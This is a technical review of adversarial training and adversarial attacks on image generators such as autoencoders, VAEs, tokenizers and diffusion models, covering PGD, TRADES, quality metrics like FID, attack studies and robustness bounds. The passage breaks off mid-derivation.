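# Adversarial training of generative models: what has been tried, and what it does to robustness and output quality

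## What adversarial training means when the model generates instead of classifying

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. During training, a program repeatedly searches for small changes to the network's inputs that make its output badly wrong, and the network then trains on the changed inputs. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. They have since tried it on generative models, which output an image instead of a label, including autoencoders, which compress a picture and rebuild it, and diffusion models, which make new pictures from random noise.

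Adversarial training makes classifiers more resistant to tampering but less accurate on ordinary images, a well-documented tradeoff. For generators, published results conflict on whether it raises or lowers clean quality, meaning the quality of the output when nobody attacks and the training data are uncorrupted. The studies also perturbed different inputs and measured quality in different ways, so their results are hard to compare without knowing both.

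### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it. They computed the change by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In the illustration from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a person still sees a panda in the altered picture, but the classifier outputs something else.

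The perturbation budget defines "small" by setting the largest change the attacker may make. Image files usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every pixel at once.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

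$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\epsilon$ the budget, and $L$ the loss, which measures the network's error. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

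Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. With a budget of 8/255 it runs as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which each value must move to raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step, for example 2/255, in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
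4. Pull any value that has moved more than 8 levels from the original back to 8. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps during training on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and up to twenty for testing. After each attack they updated the weights as if the perturbed image were an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds its exact maximum. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

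Their network, trained normally, classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack. Two of their other findings also matter for generators. When they trained against an attack that took a single gradient step at a large budget, the network overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. When they trained a very small network against PGD, it predicted one class for every input. Resisting the attack took more capacity than classifying clean images, and when capacity was short, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images.

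### TRADES: an ordinary loss plus a consistency term

The min-max objective trains only on perturbed images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two goals in a method they named TRADES:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E} \Big( L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is a consistency term, which penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. The factor $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. As Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter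 of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the digits being an easier task, which is a reason not to read much into experiments on digits alone.

The consistency term does not use the label $y$, so a classifier can also train on unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues note. This matters more for generators, which usually have no labels at all. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) started from TRADES when developing their diffusion method in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*.

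The consistency term used to train classifiers cannot be applied unchanged to a denoiser. It enforces invariance, meaning that the output should stay the same when the input changes slightly. This suits a classifier because a slightly altered panda is still a panda. A denoiser predicts the noise in its input, so it needs equivariance, meaning that its output should change in step with the perturbation, which counts as part of the noise.

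### The other meaning of "adversarial"

"Adversarial" has a different meaning in generative adversarial networks, or GANs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes two networks, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. The discriminator is trained to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator is trained to make the discriminator fail.

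GAN training is also a min-max problem, which explains some of the confusion with adversarial training. A GAN maximises over the weights of a second network, while adversarial training maximises over a small perturbation of one input. GAN training does not perturb real images, so it has no perturbation budget, and its purpose is to make the output realistic. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in the original GAN paper that people had already confused GANs with adversarial examples.

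The mix-up persists in paper titles. *Structure-Guided Adversarial Training of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Qian and colleagues) trains a diffusion model against a discriminator that compares the relations among real images in a batch with those among generated ones. *ADT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion against a discriminator built on a frozen image-recognition network. Both report better images, but neither objective includes a worst-case perturbation of an input, so these gains are not evidence that adversarial training in Mądry and colleagues' sense improves quality.

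### Autoencoders, VAEs and diffusion models

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a code $z = E(x)$, called the latent, and the decoder $D$ turns the latent back into an image. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and $D(E(x))$.

In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over latents. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, let it output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the latent. The model then draws $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and decodes that. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image:

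$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)} \log p(x|z) \; - \; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ lies from a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian. Keeping the two distributions close lets the VAE generate new images by decoding latents drawn from the prior. The two terms conflict because if every image had exactly the prior as its latent distribution, the latent would carry no information about the image. The decoder always receives a noisy latent, so it also has to tolerate small random shifts, but these are much milder than shifts optimised by an attacker.

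Diffusion models do their work in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mix a training image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ at a random step $t$ out of 1,000:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so $x_t$ is a nearly clean image at the early steps and nearly pure noise at the last ones. The denoiser $\varepsilon_\theta$ is trained to predict the noise from $x_t$ and $t$ by minimizing the squared error $\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and runs the steps in reverse. At each step it removes part of the predicted noise and, except at the final step, adds a little fresh noise.

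*A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean image, because $x_t$ is known and an estimate of $\varepsilon$ therefore fixes an estimate of $x_0$. At each step, the size of the image error is the size of the noise error multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. This factor grows very large at the noisy end, so a slight error in the noise there means a large error in the image. The choice of target therefore changes how much each step weighs in training, and weighting has large effects. When Ho and colleagues dropped the weights prescribed by the exact variational bound, their CIFAR-10 FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, improved from 13.51 to 3.17. Adding an adversarial term to the loss also shifts the balance between steps, so it could change image quality for reasons unrelated to attacks.

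Perturbed inputs might affect clean quality in another way. During training, the denoiser receives real images with noise added. During generation, it receives its own earlier outputs, and Shen and colleagues describe how the errors in them accumulate from step to step. They cite earlier work that perturbs the training inputs to imitate those errors. Tolerance to slightly wrong inputs could therefore help a diffusion model even without an attacker, whereas a classifier would not benefit in this way because it runs only once per picture.

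A latent diffusion model runs this process on the latents of a pretrained autoencoder, which takes much less compute than running it on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the encoder shrinks height and width by a power of two. A factor of 8, for example, turns a 512-by-512 image into a 64-by-64 grid. The autoencoder is trained with a GAN-style discriminator on image patches to avoid blur, so the training code may include an "adversarial loss" even if the model was never trained on adversarial examples.

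*Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) attributes a loss of detail in the generated images to training the autoencoder and the diffusion model separately, and improved FID by 6% to 20% by using the decoder's internal features in the diffusion loss. Separate training also complicates any defence, because retraining the encoder adversarially may shift the latents away from those that the diffusion model learned to produce.

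### What an attacker can change, and what counts as failure

With a classifier, failure is a wrong label. A generator offers more places to interfere, and each needs its own definition of failure.

| What the attacker changes | Where this can happen | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | Someone uploads an altered photograph for compression or editing | The output differs from the clean reconstruction by far more than the perturbation, or resembles a picture of the attacker's choice |
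| Latent | The code changes between encoder and decoder, or before a generator reads it | The decoded image has visible artefacts or different content |
| Intermediate denoising state | Someone adds a disturbance partway through generation | The remaining steps end in an unrealistic image |
| Training data | The model trains on noisy or manipulated pictures from the web | The model reproduces the corruption in new images |
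| Text prompt | A user rewords a request or adds odd strings to it | The image ignores the request, or shows content the developer meant to block |

For the autoencoder in the first row, some change in the output is correct, because a faithful autoencoder that receives $x+\delta$ should return roughly $x+\delta$. It fails when a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. A designer can train against this by using either the clean image $x$ or the model's own clean output $D(E(x))$ as the target. With $x$, the model learns to erase the perturbation and may also erase real texture of similar strength. With $D(E(x))$, as in TRADES, the model can satisfy the consistency term perfectly by returning the same grey picture for every input, and only the ordinary reconstruction loss prevents this. Zhang and colleagues built a toy classification problem with the same flaw, in which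 the classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs fails on every attacked input, and one that always answers "positive" has the lowest error under attack.

Budgets for attacks on latents are hard to compare between models, because the scale of a latent depends on the network that produced it, whereas eight brightness levels mean the same in every photograph. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) attacked the latents of StyleGANv2, a GAN that generates faces, without setting a budget. They argued that randomly shifting the distribution of the latents barely affected the pictures, but their optimised shifts did produce visible artefacts.

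Corrupted training data often involve no adversary in the strict sense. In their main tests, Briglia and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 90% of the training images, without optimising it against the model, and compared the generated pictures with the clean originals. A good result in these tests shows that the model tolerates corrupted training data, but not that it would withstand PGD.

### Measuring the quality of an image

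PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the mean squared pixel error (MSE) in decibels as $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$, where higher is better. If an attacker uses the full budget of 8 levels on every pixel, the attacked input has a PSNR of about 30 dB against the clean image. An autoencoder that copies its input faithfully therefore scores around 30 dB under such an attack, and a much lower score suggests that it amplifies the perturbation. PSNR depends only on the size of the pixel errors, so it penalises a sharp texture displaced by one pixel and can favour a blurred average that no viewer would prefer.

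SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, so it reflects visible structure more closely. It still needs the two images to line up, and the common greyscale version misses colour errors. LPIPS, the learned perceptual image patch similarity, measures the distance between the features that a pretrained recognition network computes for the two images, with lower values for closer pairs. It tolerates small displacements better than SSIM does. *Higher fidelity perceptual image and video compression* (2025) reports that most compression models built for perceptual quality add a distance such as LPIPS to their loss, so a good LPIPS score for one of these models partly reflects what its developers optimised. LPIPS can also have adversarial examples of its own, because it uses a neural network.

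These three measures compare an output with a particular original. A newly generated picture has no original, and for that case researchers use the Fréchet Inception Distance, FID. It passes a set of real and a set of generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet, and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_R - \mu_G\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\big)$$

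The subscripts stand for real and generated, and a lower FID is better. The same calculation on reconstructions gives rFID. Both scores compare whole sets of images, so an autoencoder that replaced every face with a different but realistic face could still get a good rFID. FID also treats the features as Gaussian, varies with the number of samples and does not detect a model that has memorised its training pictures. It also depends on the reference set. The diffusion model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images.

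A more basic weakness is that attackers can manipulate FID itself. Alfarra and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on real ImageNet pictures to change their Inception features. With a budget of 0.01 of the brightness range, about a third of 8/255, the FID between the original and altered sets rose from 0 to 7,929, though a viewer could not tell the sets apart. They then optimised images of pure noise until their features matched those of real pictures, and that set achieved an FID of 1.05, better than most image generators achieve.

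Their remedy, R-FID, keeps the FID formula but replaces Inception with an adversarially trained version. When they repeated the PGD attack against the new network at the same budget, R-FID reached only 4.5 in the more robust of two variants, but at three times the budget it reached 265. Ordinary blur and noise still raised R-FID steadily, as a quality measure should. StyleGANv2 scores about 2.7 on FID and 114 on R-FID, so scores on the two scales are not interchangeable.

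These are worst cases, and an ordinary generator does not optimise its output against Inception. But they show that FID can change a lot because of details no viewer notices. Adversarial training may well alter such details, so a change in FID alone is weak evidence of how the pictures look.

### Testing a defence

A model may survive an attack because it is robust or because the attack is weak. An adaptive attack, designed against the defended model with full knowledge of the defence, helps distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences that relied on masking the gradient, so that the attacker had no useful direction to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner built attacks to get around the masking, and these reduced the defended models' accuracy to between 0% and 15%.

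How robust a network appears can depend on the attack used to test it. A TRADES classifier with 84.9% clean accuracy kept 81.2% under the well-known C&W attack and 56.6% under twenty steps of PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 86.0% when the perturbations came from a normally trained copy and 45.8% when PGD used the network's own gradients. Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a test was too weak. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 of the brightness range, although an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

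Training on random noise does not replace training on adversarial examples. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a method that used Gaussian noise in place of adversarial examples reached 94.6% accuracy on clean images but only 0.15% under PGD. Diffusion models also train on Gaussian noise, but at far higher strengths, so the result does not transfer directly. It is still a reason not to assume that they are robust to optimised perturbations.

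Models that use randomness need extra care. A VAE draws a new latent each time it runs, and many diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the gradient an attacker computes depends on the draw. A perturbation optimised for one draw may fail on the next, and the model then looks robust when the attacker was only following noise. The answer is to average the gradient over $K$ draws before each step:

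$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon L(x+\delta,\varepsilon) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,\varepsilon_k)$$

Kingma and Welling estimate their training gradient in the same way and found one draw per image sufficient with batches of about 100 images, because the noise averages out across the batch. An attacker works on a single image, so there is no batch to average over. PGD also keeps only the sign of the gradient, so a noisy estimate can move a pixel a full step in the wrong direction. The final test should use draws that were not used in the optimisation.

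Diffusion models are also harder to attack in practice, because an attack on the finished picture has to carry gradients back through every denoising step. This takes a great deal of memory and, as Shen and colleagues explain for fine-tuning, can make the gradients explode. Evaluators might attack a single step or a shortened chain to save computation, but the full chain may still be vulnerable even if that attack fails.

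## Attacks on autoencoders that were not trained to resist them

Several groups have attacked ordinary autoencoders by changing only the input and keeping the model's weights fixed. These experiments measure whether an undefended model fails and how large a change that takes, but they do not test whether adversarial training would prevent the failure.

### Making an autoencoder rebuild a different picture

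*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a case where such an attack would matter. A sender and a receiver share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the latent, which the receiver decodes. An attacker with a copy of the VAE gives the sender a slightly altered photograph of a kitten. The sender sees a kitten and sends the latent, but the receiver's decoder produces a picture the attacker chose, such as a request for money.

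At about the same time, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, built a targeted attack of this kind. They first tried to push the output directly towards the target picture, which only blurred it. They then matched the latents instead:

$$\min_d \; \Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\,\|d\| \qquad \text{where } z_a = E(x+d)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $d$ is the distortion added to it, and $z_t$ is the latent of the target. For a VAE, $\Delta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two latent distributions. The constant $C$ sets the penalty on distortion, in place of a fixed limit on its size. Lowering $C$ lets the attacker get closer to the target by distorting the image more.

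An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but an attack on an autoencoder has no such threshold. Tabacof and colleagues therefore ran each attack with 100 values of $C$, using 25 pairs of images from MNIST and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They plotted the distance between the altered and original inputs against the distance between the output and the target. As the distortion of the input increased, the output's distance from the target fell almost linearly, then levelled off once the output matched the target about as well as the model allowed. Changes as small as those that fool a classifier barely affected the reconstruction. With hand-tuned values of $C$, they did find some inputs that still resembled the original and produced something close to the target.

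The comparison with classifiers makes autoencoders look a little more robust than they are. When Tabacof and colleagues plotted a classifier's raw scores instead of its probabilities, they found the same straight line as for autoencoders. A classifier's last layer turns a gradual change in score into a sudden jump in probability, and an autoencoder has no such layer.

Kos and colleagues had more success attacking VAEs and VAE-GANs, which are VAEs trained with a discriminator as well. On SVHN, with a zero as the target, about 85 of 100 attacks through the latent produced convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 attacks that optimised the output. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the output attack worked slightly better than the latent attack, so the failure that Tabacof and colleagues saw does not always occur. The output attack took three to four times as long because it has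 to run the decoder at every step.

The distortions were large by the standards of classifier attacks. For the latent attack, the root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.105 on MNIST, 0.051 on SVHN and 0.088 on CelebA. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are about 27/255, 13/255 and 22/255, all well above a classifier-attack budget of 8/255. Random noise of the same strength did not noticeably change the MNIST reconstructions, so the damage depended on the optimised pattern as well as its size.

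In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018), Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle named these graphs distortion–distortion plots and reduced each curve to one number, the area under it after scaling both axes to run from 0 to 1. An area near 1 means the output stays far from the target however much the attacker distorts the input. If the curve falls in a straight line to zero, the area is half the distortion needed to reach the target, so a score of 0.25 means the attacker must change the input by half the distance between the two original pictures.

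Under the latent attack, a simple VAE averaged 0.25 over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. DRAW, a VAE that builds its picture in 16 steps with an attention mechanism, averaged 0.95. When Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues attacked the output instead, DRAW fell to 0.47 and the simple VAE scored 0.27, so much of DRAW's advantage depended on the choice of attack. None of their attacks produced a convincing target without visibly distorting the input.

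### Attacks without a target

An untargeted attack only has to spoil the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues tried to move the latent as far as possible from its original position, but with no limit on that distance the optimisation usually failed to give a reasonable adversarial example. A perturbation budget solves this problem. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, introduced the "maximum damage" attack, which looks for the perturbation that moves the decoded picture furthest:

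$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le c} \; \big\| D\big(\mu(x+\delta) + \eta\,\sigma(x+\delta)\big) - D\big(\mu(x)\big) \big\|_2$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder outputs, and $\eta$ is random noise. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), most of the damage came from changes to $\mu$. The tests allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 10. On a 28-by-28-pixel digit with values from 0 to 1, that permits a root-mean-square change of 0.36, more than ten times what a per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) perturbs the latent directly instead of going through the encoder.

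*Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2021) used an untargeted attack that needs less computation. The attack treats the encoder as linear near the original image and maximises $\|J\epsilon\|^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the latent mean with respect to the pixels. The attacker computes $J$ only once per image.

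They also proposed measuring the latent and the picture separately. They compared the clean and attacked codes using a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and compared pictures using multi-scale SSIM, which applies SSIM at several resolutions and equals 1 for identical images. In a successful attack, multi-scale SSIM is high between the two inputs and low between their reconstructions.

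The two kinds of measure disagreed for the β-VAE, which multiplies the divergence term in the VAE loss by a factor β. Camuto and colleagues had found that a larger β made their models more resistant. On Fashion-MNIST, Kuzina and colleagues confirmed that attacks moved the latent less as β rose, but the decoded pictures still resembled the attacker's target more than the original, even at large β. This is probably because a large β pulls all latents towards the same prior, which shrinks the distances between them whether or not the decoder becomes more resistant. The average divergence from the prior fell from 15.1 at β = 1 to 3.9 at β = 10.

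Kuzina and colleagues then attacked a CelebA-trained NVAE, a hierarchical VAE with many levels of latents. They matched only the top levels to those of the target, assuming that these control the image's broad content and the lower levels control its details.

| Measure | 1 top level attacked | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
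| Similarity of their reconstructions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Similarity of the attacked and target reconstructions | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Change in the latent | 270 | 281 | 328 | 803 |

The attacked faces took on the target's pose, hairstyle and smile, although the inputs had hardly changed. Attacking eight levels moved the latent about three times as far as attacking one, but damaged the picture less. These averages cover only 45 attacked images, but together with the β-VAE results they are a good reason to judge robustness by the decoded picture.

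### Differences between groups of people

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, tested whether a VAE is more robust to attacks on some faces than on others. They trained β-VAEs on CelebA with β set to 1, 5 and 10, and attacked 60 training images from each of four groups: young men, young women, old men and old women. Their maximum damage attack maximises the change in the latent, whereas Camuto and colleagues' attack of the same name maximises the change in the output.

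At β = 1, attacks changed the reconstructions of older people more than those of younger people, and changed those of old women, the smallest group in the data, the most. Group size cannot be the only cause, because women's pictures were more vulnerable than men's even though CelebA contains more women. Raising β is not a dependable defence, because setting it to 5 reduced the damage for every group, but at β = 10 the damage returned to roughly its level at β = 1.

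Some attacked pictures of old women came out looking like young women. At β = 5, a separate age classifier was right on 90% of the clean reconstructions of old women and 77% of the attacked ones, a loss of 8 images out of 60. No other group lost more than 2. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found that in some of these cases, the attack had moved the image's latent in among those of young women. But at β = 1, a gender classifier's accuracy fell most on young men, from 95% to 63%. The study used visible perturbations because weaker ones might have left some outputs undamaged and made the groups hard to compare. It is good evidence that vulnerability differs between groups, but 60 images per group are too few to estimate by how much.

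### Stronger attacks and newer autoencoders

Some of the autoencoders' apparent resistance in the early experiments may have been due to weak attacks. The gradient that guides an attack passes backwards through every layer of the network, and a layer whose weight matrix has singular values near zero can shrink that gradient to almost nothing. This unintentionally has the same effect as gradient-masking defences for classifiers.

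The same three researchers and a fourth colleague addressed this with an attack named GRILL, which Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) present in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*. GRILL maximises a product:

$$\delta^* \sum_k \delta_k$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the change in the final picture and $\delta_k$ is the change after layer $k$. By the product rule, the gradient is $(\sum_k \delta_k)\nabla\delta^* + \delta^*\sum_k\nabla\delta_k$. If $\nabla\delta^*$ vanishes, the second term can still guide the attack through the earlier layers.

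The GRILL paper tested its attack on five autoencoders, mostly with a single perturbation optimised to damage every image. On DiffAE, which decodes with a diffusion model, GRILL distorted the output 14% to 16% more than the best older attack. On a β-VAE and a masked autoencoder, whose layers have fewer near-zero singular values, GRILL did about as well as the older attacks. The gap widened when the models had a defence that adjusts the latent before decoding. GRILL then caused up to 102% more distortion than the strongest older attack on NVAE and up to 78% more on the β-VAE. Testing with only the older attacks would have made the defence look much better than it was.

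Many recent systems use discrete tokenizers, autoencoders that replace each part of the latent with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A decoder can turn the resulting tokens back into a picture, or a language model can read them. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these tokenizers by moving the latent as far as possible before this rounding step. In a comparison by eye at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, TiTok's reconstructions were the most distorted, while the subjects in FlexTok's remained clearly recognisable. Similar attacks had been about equally effective across tokenizers against classifiers that read the tokens, so the damage to classification did not predict the damage to the picture. A label-based attack at 2/255 reduced ImageNet accuracy with the UniTok tokenizer from 67.3% to zero.

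In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) measured this split on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions. Their attacks could change each pixel by at most 2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a single brightness level. They scored diagnoses by AUC, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the classifier ranks every pair of cases in the wrong order. An attack that used no labels cut the AUC of a classifier given the tokens of MedITok, a medical tokenizer, from 0.919 to 0.239. The AUC of a classifier given the decoded pictures fell only from 0.954 to 0.923.

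A second attack, which used the correct diagnosis, had the opposite effect. It drove the AUC on decoded pictures to 0.013 or less with all four tokenizers and did much less harm to classifiers that took the tokens as input. This is weak evidence against the tokenizers, because the image classifier's AUC also fell to zero when Loughzali and colleagues attacked it directly, without any tokenizer. A faithful autoencoder would pass on a perturbation that fools the classifier, so the failure may lie in the classifier.

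The number of altered tokens is also a poor measure of damage. Two label-free attacks each changed about 99% of MedITok's tokens, but the one that stopped pushing once a token had changed left the AUC at 0.868, while the one that kept pushing lowered it to 0.239.

### Protective perturbations

PhotoGuard, Glaze and Mist use the same weakness to protect artists, photographers and others who publish pictures from having their work edited or their style imitated with an image generator. The owner takes the role of attacker, turning the picture into an adversarial example by adding a faint perturbation before publishing it. If someone then feeds the picture to a latent diffusion model, the encoder produces a misleading latent, and the edit or imitation goes wrong.

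The tools optimise different things, according to the survey *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In its encoder version, PhotoGuard moves the picture's latent towards that of a chosen target, such as pure noise. Glaze makes a copy of the artwork in an unrelated style, then moves the artwork's latent towards the copy's. It limits the visible change with LPIPS instead of a cap on each pixel. Mist attacks the encoder and the denoiser together, and works best when its target picture has high contrast and sharp edges.

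Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, investigated which part of the model is vulnerable to protective perturbations. With pixels and latents on a common scale, they found that these perturbations could change the latent ten times as much as the picture. Decoding the altered latent without running the denoiser produced much the same blur or false patterns as in the finished edits. Perturbing the latent directly, with a budget nearly ten times that for pixels, did little to mislead the denoiser. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) also reports, from small experiments, that attacks are much weaker without the encoder's gradients. The tenfold figure describes the latent diffusion models of 2023 and may not hold for generators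 with newer autoencoders.

Someone who wants to use a protected picture can also process it first. Peng and colleagues list JPEG compression and added Gaussian noise among the countermeasures, and report that PhotoGuard's developers found its perturbations easy to weaken. A more robust encoder might also remove the protection, and *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) tests an adversarially retrained encoder against all three tools.

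## What mathematical analysis predicts about the trade-off

Mathematical analysis can estimate how much detail a model loses for a given resistance to attack. The exact results cover simple, mostly linear models. The guarantees are weak for real networks, but the analysis still predicts which parts of an image degrade.

### r-robustness

A VAE's output has no threshold comparable to a changed label, and the random draw of the latent alters it even when the input stays fixed. Camuto and colleagues therefore defined robustness with a radius and a probability. A model $f$ is r-robust to a perturbation $\delta$ of the input $x$ if

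$$P\big(\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| \le r\big) > \tfrac12$$

In words, the output more likely than not stays within a distance $r$ of where it was. For a VAE, they measure this distance from the picture decoded from the clean image's mean latent. The margin $R(x)$ is the size below which every perturbation of $x$ meets the condition. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on it:

$$R(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\min_i \sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p_r)}{\|J(x)\|_F}$$

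Here $\sigma_i$ is the encoder's standard deviation for the $i$-th number in the latent, and $p_r$ is the probability that the reconstruction lands within $r$ when there is no attack. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the latent mean with respect to the pixels, and $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The proof bounds how far the latent can shift before the probability falls from $p_r$ to one half. The probability falls fastest for a decoder whose good and bad regions meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to the latent direction with the least noise. For that decoder, a shift of $\min_i\sigma_i\,\Phi^{-1}(p_r)$ brings the probability down to one half. A pixel perturbation $\delta$ moves the latent mean by at most about $\|J\|_F\|\delta\|$, so dividing that shift by $\|J\|_F$ gives the bound. For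 example, if $p_r$ is 0.9, the smallest $\sigma_i$ is 0.1 and $\|J\|_F$ is 0.5, the margin is at least $0.1 \times 1.28 / 0.5 \approx 0.26$. On a 28-by-28-pixel digit, this is a root-mean-square change of about 2/255 per pixel.

The theorem assumes that the latent noise is Gaussian and independent across dimensions, and that the attack moves only the mean of the latent. It also uses a linear approximation of the encoder around $x$. For networks with piecewise linear activations, this approximation is exact close to the image, but a large perturbation can leave the linear region. Camuto and colleagues compared the bound with margins they estimated by attacking five networks on 25 inputs, and found that the bound and the estimates were nearly proportional. The estimates may be too high, because a stronger attack could find a smaller harmful perturbation.

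According to the formula, a designer can raise the margin by making the latent noisier or the encoder less sensitive to its input. Penalising $J$ directly made the VAEs worse generators, so Camuto and colleagues instead trained MNIST models with a constant of up to 1 added to $\sigma$. The margin grew as the constant increased.

This gain probably comes from the decoder learning to tolerate shifts in the latent, which it could do because Camuto and colleagues retrained the whole model at each noise level. More noise alone can have the opposite effect. With a one-dimensional latent, a decoder of slope 1 and $r = 0.5$, raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_r)$ from 0.49 to 0.39, because the noise pushes more reconstructions outside the radius.

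The same theorem helps explain why they found β-VAEs more resistant as β rises. They showed that the ideal encoder distribution for a β-VAE is

$$q(z|x) \;\propto\; p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$$

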